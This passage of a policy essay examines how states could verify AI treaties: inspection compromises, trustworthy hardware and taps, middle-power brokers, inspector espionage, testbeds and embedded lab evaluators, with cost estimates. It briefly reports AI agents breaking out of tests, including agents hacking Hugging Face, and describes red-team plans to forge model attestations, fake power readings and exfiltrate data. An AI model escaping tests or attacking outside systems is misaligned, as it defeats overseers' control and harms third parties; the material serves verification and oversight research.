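Harack and colleagues expect the inspecting side to prefer direct checks, because they give more reliable information, and the inspected side to prefer an intermediary, such as a domestic regulator, because this protects its secrets. If the compromise favours the inspected side, most governments will read summaries from the intermediary instead of checking directly.

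Experts can't settle everything, however. In an August 2026 War on the Rocks article, Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

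An AI agreement would need similar numbers, such as how many unexplained chip-hours justify a visit. Engineers could say how large a model those hours could train, but ministers would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

### Who can examine the equipment?

Governments also have to trust the instruments. Each side fears that the other's taps, chips and cameras do more than they should. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors are more likely to install their own cameras in a data centre than to rely on the operator's, which then gives the operator reason to worry about the inspectors' cameras.

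Advanced chips are the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues explain that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying one chip reveals little about the next, since there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. If an adversary has tampered with one chip out of 10,000, inspectors who take 100 apart have a 1% chance of finding it. Missing one altered chip may not matter if cheating requires thousands of them, but it does if one is enough to leak secrets.

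Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to protect a chip from design to manufacture in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that none is sufficient alone. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm, and think neutral verification authorities could help.

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, raises the same problem. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement identifying the code it is running. But an inspector can trust that statement only as much as they trust the hardware that holds the key.

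National model programmes that depend on imported chips, as the Swiss and Japanese ones do, give a state very little ability to examine any of this. Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026) report in *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* that Nvidia has pledged 260,000 chips to South Korea by 2030, for Samsung, Hyundai, SK and Naver.

The Korean project counts a model as home-made only if Koreans designed and trained it from scratch. The government eliminated Naver, one of the country's best-known developers, because its model used an image-processing component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Yet the programme can run on American chips, so a model can count as fully Korean even if nobody in Korea can say exactly what those chips do.

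South Korea does know a great deal about one part of the hardware. Samsung and SK Hynix have about 90% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the AI chip and feeds it data, according to The Diplomat (2025). A tap could go on the connection between the chip and this memory, but Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to fit one there, partly because the connection carries terabytes per second. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second and have more open specifications, but a tap on them would reveal less of what the chips are doing.

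Korean memory engineers would be good people to ask whether the more revealing tap could work. But their expertise comes from making memory, and they would have it even if Korea had never trained a language model. Their employers also sell memory for the chips that inspectors would examine, so a rival might not regard the engineers as impartial.

Much of the verification equipment could be simpler than an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that experts can reliably image older chips with a single layer and larger components. CST, a council that advises the British government on science, estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million, while a factory to make such chips costs about $20 billion. A verification chip based on older technology should be cheaper to design, so a medium-sized state could probably afford it. But if another country manufactured the chip, the state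 would have to make sure the factory followed the design.

Harack and colleagues also suggest installing three independent devices on the same cable, one from each side and one from a credible third party. All three would calculate the same hashes, and a mismatch would alert everybody. A third state could supply the extra device, but it would need network and chip engineers to do so.

Cankaya and colleagues try not to rely on anyone's reputation. Their tap writes random numbers into the data packets, and whoever chose these numbers could hide a message in them. So each side chooses a number, locks it in with a hash and only then reveals it. A computer compares the two digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one side chooses 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. The actual numbers would be much longer. Neither side can steer the result, because each has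 to choose before seeing the other's number.

The designers still want security specialists to attack the device. If it works, it will matter much less which country supplied the parts.

### Middle powers as brokers

A state may also gain credibility from its position between rivals. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) calls capable middle powers with room to manoeuvre "technological swing states" and compares South Korea, Singapore and India.

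Tran argues that regulators rely on procedures such as audits and certificates because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model arrives at its answers, and because companies and governments have reasons to keep their models secret. Whoever runs these procedures gains authority. Tran sees an opening here for a middle power with good institutions and ties to both the United States and China, which can certify and mediate when the two can't verify each other's claims.

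According to Tran, South Korea's strength is that both the United States and China need its chips. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is also an American ally. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore has undersea cables, large data centres and an AI governance framework, first issued in 2019, that industry groups have adopted. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to put economic development on the AI agenda, and it has influence among poorer countries.

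Hardly any of this concerns building models. South Korea's plan for domestic models comes up briefly, as a way to depend less on others. Tran counts India among the three successful brokers even though she describes it as not dominant in frontier models, which suggests that brokers don't need strong models of their own. Her evidence suggests that supply chains, institutions and diplomatic ties matter more.

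It also doesn't show that either great power would accept a broker's findings. The waivers for Korean factories are evidence of bargaining power in Washington, not trust. Singapore's framework helps companies that want to show they are well run, whereas a treaty inspector may face a government that is hiding something. Tran acknowledges the limits of three selected cases and doesn't claim a full causal theory.

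Applying the argument to training raises a further problem, because the opacity Tran describes is about why a model gives a particular answer, and an inspector who adds up chip-hours doesn't need to know that. Things in a data centre are hard to see because the operator hides them or the instruments are poor, and better instruments would leave less work for a broker.

Experts also disagree about whether South Korea holds a middle position between the United States and China. Draudt-Véjares and Lee write that it is not pursuing a strategy of ambiguity and that in the 2020s it chose to align heavily with the United States. In October 2025 the two countries agreed to cooperate on AI hardware, models, applications and standards. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold 2025) presents the country as an ally in the AI competition with China. A Chinese official would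 be unlikely to accept such a state as neutral. But Draudt-Véjares and Lee also mention a lingering suspicion in Washington that Seoul was hedging, so neither side might trust South Korea enough.

An opinion piece in The Korea Times makes a different case for South Korea, arguing that middle powers can bring the rivals together because nobody suspects them of wanting to dominate, even though they may not have the leading AI companies. This argument relies partly on their weakness in AI, so it will become less convincing the closer South Korea gets to its government's goal of becoming one of the top three AI powers.

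A state could also act as a broker without having its own model, by hosting the checks. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre where both rivals could run checks on sensitive models. Both would monitor the building, and nothing could go in or out unless they agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe the computers if the other tried to seize them. The host would gain little power from this, especially if several countries had such centres, because no single host could then threaten to shut the system down. The host would need to be acceptable to both sides and very good at security. Protecting a data centre from attack by a capable state is still an unsolved problem.

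### The inspector as a possible spy

Skill can also make an inspector less welcome. Chemical inspections raised fears of industrial espionage, and those fears would be at least as strong in AI, where the inspectors might come from a direct competitor.

Daley argues that each increase in assurance may expose more valuable information. To find out whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what passes between them. The answers could also show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. With better analysis, a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and stored data may reveal more in ten years than anyone can extract now.

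Experience of training models has much the same effect as better analysis, because it lets an inspector learn more from the same log. Suppose an engineer from a state with 10,000 chips discovers how a rival raised its utilisation from 30% to 40%. If the engineer's colleagues can copy the method, their cluster will do as much work as about 13,300 chips did at the old rate. An inspector from a state without a large cluster could not use the method this way at home, so the inspected party may well prefer that inspector.

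But the lack of a national programme removes only one of several motives for spying. A state without a programme could still pass secrets to its allies, and an inspector could sell them to a company abroad.

The danger also depends on what inspectors can see. Harack and colleagues think people walking through a data centre would notice little beyond the layout, equipment and cables they came to check. Sensitive information is more likely to leak through instruments and records. For instance, power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal data that a chip is processing, but totals over a longer period can't.

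Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told, and that the answer to the treaty question should be separable from everything else. The information barrier that Britain and Norway built for plutonium did this for one measurement. Daley considers it a conjecture that anyone could do the same for a large AI cluster against a hostile state.

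If the filtered evidence leaves serious doubt, someone may have to look at the secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could do this inside a closed facility and then live apart from most of society for a time. They would see the most sensitive material early in their service, then do less sensitive work while still under travel limits. This might work, but engineers who could earn very high salaries at an AI company would need a strong sense of duty to apply.

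States can already reject individual inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them the inspectors' names in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency also needs a state's consent to the inspectors it assigns there. This is a reasonable protection against spies, but a cheating state could use it to keep out the inspectors most likely to catch it.

AI inspections would be especially vulnerable to states rejecting particular inspectors, because so few people have the relevant experience. Suppose an agency has 200 inspectors, of whom 12 have trained large models. A state could reject those 12 and still call itself cooperative because it refused only 6% of the staff, but it would have removed the people best able to judge a training log. An agreement could limit the number of refusals or require the state to accept a replacement with the same background. The agency could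 also keep its model builders at headquarters, where they would advise the visiting team using filtered data. They would see fewer secrets but also miss any evidence the filter removed.

### A state with a champion to protect

A government with a national champion, a company it supports as the country's leader in its field, may want weak rules because that company would have to obey them. It may also be lenient about the kinds of violations the company might want to commit later.

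The EU's AI Act gives some idea of the pressure. According to Tran, early drafts had strict requirements for explaining high-risk systems, but the final text allows disclosure only where "strictly necessary", a term it doesn't define. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the Act to slow innovation, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving abroad. Companies have a reason to say this, and the survey doesn't show how much they influenced any government.

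France would be a good place to look for that influence, because it took part in the negotiations and is home to Mistral. A researcher could compare what the French government and Mistral each asked for, and when. Similar positions would be weak evidence of a conflict of interest, since a government can agree with a company for its own reasons. A change in the government's position after Mistral lobbied it would be stronger evidence. It would also matter whether France continued to resist the rules once they were law.

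The conflict doesn't always lead to weak rules. Switzerland could support a worldwide limit of 10²⁵ operations without giving up anything it has done so far, because Apertus stayed below that. A country whose companies train models with ten times as many operations would object. A state with a medium-sized programme may favour rules that are strict on all larger programmes. Other governments should be wary of its advice on where to set the limit, but they have less reason to expect it to be lenient with the largest developers.

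Some governments also enforce rules against their own companies. The Korean government eliminated Naver from a government competition even though the company had led the country's debate on sovereign AI since 2021. This was a fairly easy case, because the rule served the government's own aim and other Korean competitors remained. Reporting a national champion to a foreign inspectorate would be much harder.

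States without a national AI champion also have interests that can affect their inspections. Britain's testers once lost assured access to American models, and a government in that position may hesitate to accuse an American company. A state with a good model of its own would depend less on that access, so it could more easily report an unwelcome finding. Relying on imported chips limits this benefit, because a country waiting for 260,000 of them from Nvidia still has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

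### When owning models helps

The effect of model-building experience depends on which side people expect the inspector to favor. In the earlier example of the suspicious government, suppose the inspector comes from a state friendly to the one under inspection, and there is a 20% chance that this inspector would declare the site clean whatever the evidence. If the inspector reports a violation, the chance that it is real is 67%, the same as for an impartial inspector, because this bias could lead the inspector to hide a violation but not to invent one.

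Now suppose that training models has taught the inspector to recognise innocent faults, so that the share of honest operators it accuses by mistake falls from 5% to 1%. The chance that the friendly inspector's accusation is true rises from 67% to 91%. For the inspector the government suspects of coming to accuse, the same improvement raises the chance only from 30% to 33%.

Owning models adds most to a state's credibility when its findings go against its own interests. Because South Korea is a US ally, its engineers could make a strong case that an American company had broken an agreement, and their experience building models would strengthen it. They would find it much harder to convince governments friendly to China of a Chinese violation. Ownership lowers a state's credibility when it competes with the state it inspects, because it could use stolen secrets and benefit from the accusation.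 Ownership also lowers credibility when the state has to judge a practice that its own leading AI company relies on.

An agency could use these leanings by pairing experienced engineers from states on opposite sides and publishing an accusation only if both sign it. If the two made mistakes independently at the original error rates, a joint accusation would be about 88% likely to be true, and the pair would fail to accuse about a third of cheats. Independence is an optimistic assumption because both engineers would be reading the same logs.

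## Could states get the same expertise more cheaply?

A government that trains a model mainly to produce inspectors may end up with very few. None of the 28 people credited with training Apertus or running its machines has to work on verification afterwards. The same money could instead pay for a place to practise inspections, for hiring people who have already trained large models, or for courses.

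### A public cluster to practise on

Lucid Computing, a startup building a test bed for attacking verification devices, has found a European host for it, a research institute that runs clusters for domestic users with government funding. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers of eight Nvidia H100 chips each. That version's equipment has to support claims about where the servers are, what the operator has used them for, and which model they have loaded.

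A small control computer starts before each server, checks the built-in software of its components and signs the power readings. Protected areas inside the processors produce a signed statement of which model is loaded. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic without keeping its contents. Another computer compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can remove one from the series without being detected.

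The host institute directs the attack on all this and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance. The attackers, known as a red team, will try to replace firmware, forge statements about the model, fake power readings and send data out over hidden network routes. Lucid and the institute are to agree before testing how they will publish the results, including the failures.

One target is to estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10%. This would be good for a first attempt but loose for a treaty. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example had 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so a consistent 10% error could hide 720,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

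The project is planned to last 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid itself says that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, that the system cannot detect undeclared chips, and that some information will still leak through side channels such as power use. Lucid does not consider the system ready for a treaty.

The host's staff will learn how to install such devices without disrupting other users, and how a cheat might defeat them. They won't learn why large runs lose so much time, because those problems don't arise with only 16 chips. But the test bed fills a gap that model building doesn't. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and finds that work on attacks against recomputation has not started. To work on these problems, engineers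 need a building and some machines they are allowed to modify.

For this purpose, a national cluster matters more than a national model, because the cluster's owner can let outsiders attach taps to it. As in the Swiss case, its staff could also learn about time lost during training, but only while someone is running a very demanding training job. A cluster that hosts only small jobs would be useful for testing devices, but its staff would learn little about what a month of honest training looks like. The demanding job need not be a national project, since a company or a foreign university could bring its own model.

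### Hiring people and exchanging staff

A government can also hire from AI companies, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A recruit from one of the largest developers may have worked on training runs many times bigger than any a medium-sized country could afford. But the recruit's knowledge is current only up to the day they left, and a company can hire them back.

Staff exchanges could spread such people's knowledge among governments, but the announcements of the two 2026 agreements give no numbers or dates for them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the memorandum ministers signed in Canberra on 25 May will "open the door" to exchanges between the two countries' institutes. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in the autumn, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports that they are "exploring"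 exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Exchanges between testing institutes would also mostly teach people to test finished models. An institute preparing to inspect training runs would do better to send two or three people to a supercomputing centre for the length of a large run.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does such tests itself and would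 gain work from deeper access.

Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

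METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has more access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools since October, broadly like Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for information such as customer data and some details of model design. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but bank inspectors have legal authority.

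Some evidence already suggests that outsiders with good access can reach their own conclusions. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A government would want an inspector to be able to publish this kind of disagreement.

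OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

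Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (both reported in Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

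These placements come close to Collins's years among the physicists. METR's staff will see saved copies of a model from a very large run, samples of what it wrote during training, and records from the monitoring systems. No national programme outside the United States and China is likely to offer that access. But the assessors are looking for models that misbehave rather than hidden jobs, so they could work there for months without asking whether the declared jobs account for all the chip-hours.

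Foreign governments would also find it hard to benefit. The evaluators work for private organisations, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as an example of what is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who learned the company's utilisation might not be free to tell a ministry. A government could hire the evaluators afterwards, but the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods that may delay this, depending on their terms.

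### Measuring something together

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 began in Nevada, with the American and Soviet flags side by side on the tower at the test site. A simplified formula shows why one shared measurement was worth the trouble. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude they record, using an equation of roughly the form

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the size in kilotons and a depends on the rock. Suppose they record a magnitude of 5.8. If a is 4.0, the explosion was about 250 kilotons, but if a is 4.3, it was only 100. Under a limit of 150 kilotons, the wrong value of a would make an honest test look like a violation. A single explosion of known size at that site is enough to correct it.

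Two rival states could do something similar with a training run. Engineers from both would watch a job of known size, say 10²² operations, on a cluster in each country. If the job used 5,000 kilowatt-hours on one cluster, that cluster performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, and a later job there that used 5 million kilowatt-hours would come to about 10²⁵ operations. These figures are invented, but a job of 10²² operations would take 1,000 chips only about seven hours at 40% utilisation.

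The result would not last as long as the one from Nevada, because an operator can change the software or shift electricity from memory to calculation, as the Swiss did, while the rock under a test site stays the same. The engineers would have to repeat the experiment after each major change, and they would need experience training models to know which changes matter.

A joint experiment also teaches engineers to work with officials from the other side. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that even the best technical work may fail when people try to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions. Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, consider politics, rather than technology, the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. They advise AI researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose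 an "expert verification exchange". Nuclear specialists can explain how negotiators agreed on what counts as a missile or a violation, which engineers don't learn by training a model.

The proposal is not enough on its own. Diplomats and nuclear inspectors can teach engineers to write a definition that holds up in a dispute, but someone still has to notice that relabelling a few machines would get around the definition.

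### Training inspectors and keeping them

A state could also teach inspection directly. Suppose 20 trainees with backgrounds in networks, statistics and software take a six-month course that includes two weeks running a training job on 1,000 chips. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, they would see only about seven interruptions, so instructors would have to cause more. The instructors could also hide a second job on the cluster and give the trainees the logs. Unlike engineers on a real project, the trainees would learn afterwards whether their conclusions were right.

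Instructors could not reproduce faults they had never encountered, so the course would depend on other people's training runs to reveal new ones. It could still pass on the experience of a few builders to many inspectors, particularly if builders publish their failures.

The chemical inspectorate in The Hague shows how an agency can lose expertise after acquiring it. A large part of its inspectors' work was watching states destroy their chemical weapons. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, written when states had destroyed about 70% of declared stocks, Daoudi, Hart and colleagues (2012) warned that as this work declined, a "thinning out" of capacity and expertise could weaken the agency's other work, including other kinds of verification. An AI inspectorate might face the same problem if it needed hundreds of people for the first count of chips, then let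 most of them go, and the next suspicious training run came years later.

Term limits for inspectors would make this worse. Suppose an AI inspectorate employs 200 people and lets nobody stay for more than seven years. It has to replace about 29 people a year, and at any time some 70% of its staff have served for less than five years, which is how long newcomers at Los Alamos needed to become useful. But inspecting clusters is probably quicker to learn than designing bombs. Turnover also does less harm in a field where knowledge of software goes out of date quickly, and new recruits may have more recent experience than the people they replace.

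### What the options cost

Public figures for national model programmes are hard to compare with the British institute's $80 million a year. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI, enough to fund the institute for more than 900 years, but that sum presumably covers far more than training models. The table therefore uses assumed prices: $2 to rent an AI chip for an hour, $30,000 to buy one, and $300,000 a year for an engineer, including overheads.

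| Option | Calculation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for a cluster like the one Noetra plans | 27,500 chips | $825 million, without buildings or electricity |
| British testing institute | One year's budget | $80 million |
| A model like Apertus | 6 million chip-hours, 28 people for a year | $20 million |
| A test bed like Lucid's | 16 chips and ten people for 18 months | $5 million |
| The inspectors' course | 336,000 chip-hours, 20 people for six months | $4 million |
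| Evaluators inside a company | Six people for a year | $2 million |
| One joint measurement | 7,000 chip-hours, 20 people for a month | $0.5 million |

These figures are rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. The one for Apertus leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, and the one for the course leaves out the cost of teachers. Still, the chips clearly cost far more than the expertise. A country that already owns a suitable cluster, as Switzerland does, can train a medium-sized model for about a quarter of what Britain spends on testing in a year. A country that has to buy the cluster first would need much stronger reasons than verification to do so.

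A government could put about 100 people through the course for what Apertus cost. They would know less than the Swiss engineers about training models, but more about ways to cheat on an agreement. It is unclear which group would catch more violations, though the experiment with hidden jobs described in the first section would help to find out.

If the government is going to train a model anyway, it could place four future inspectors on the team for a year, for about $1.2 million, and they would see real faults as they happened. This is probably the cheapest way to get hands-on experience of a large training run.

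In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they want policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the dangers prove unlikely. They find such policies in several areas, including verification technology and the government's own understanding of AI. Their standard is useful for judging this kind of spending. A test bed meets it well, because companies can use better security whether or not anyone signs a treaty. A national model meets it only if people find the model useful.

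### If the access is withdrawn

Supporters of national programmes can reply that most of the cheaper options depend on someone else's permission. Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access voluntarily and can change the terms, and the US government could again restrict Britain's access to new models. A domestic programme would continue in either case.

A domestic programme's engineers would keep their skills, but so would the people a government had already hired or trained. The programme also depends on imports. If the United States stopped supplying chips and updates, the programme could continue for some time with the machines it had, but its engineers' experience would become less and less relevant to the newest data centres.

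The reply is more convincing when the company teaching the inspectors may later be inspected by them. NDTV Profit reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" in policing AI. If British inspectors could learn about large training runs only from American companies that hosted them, those companies could stop hosting them after an unwelcome finding, and the inspectors would know this before they reported one. Some regular practice in Britain would reduce that pressure. Training one medium-sized model every two years on a public cluster would cost about $10 million a year under the assumptions above, or an eighth of the institute's budget, if the country already had the chips.
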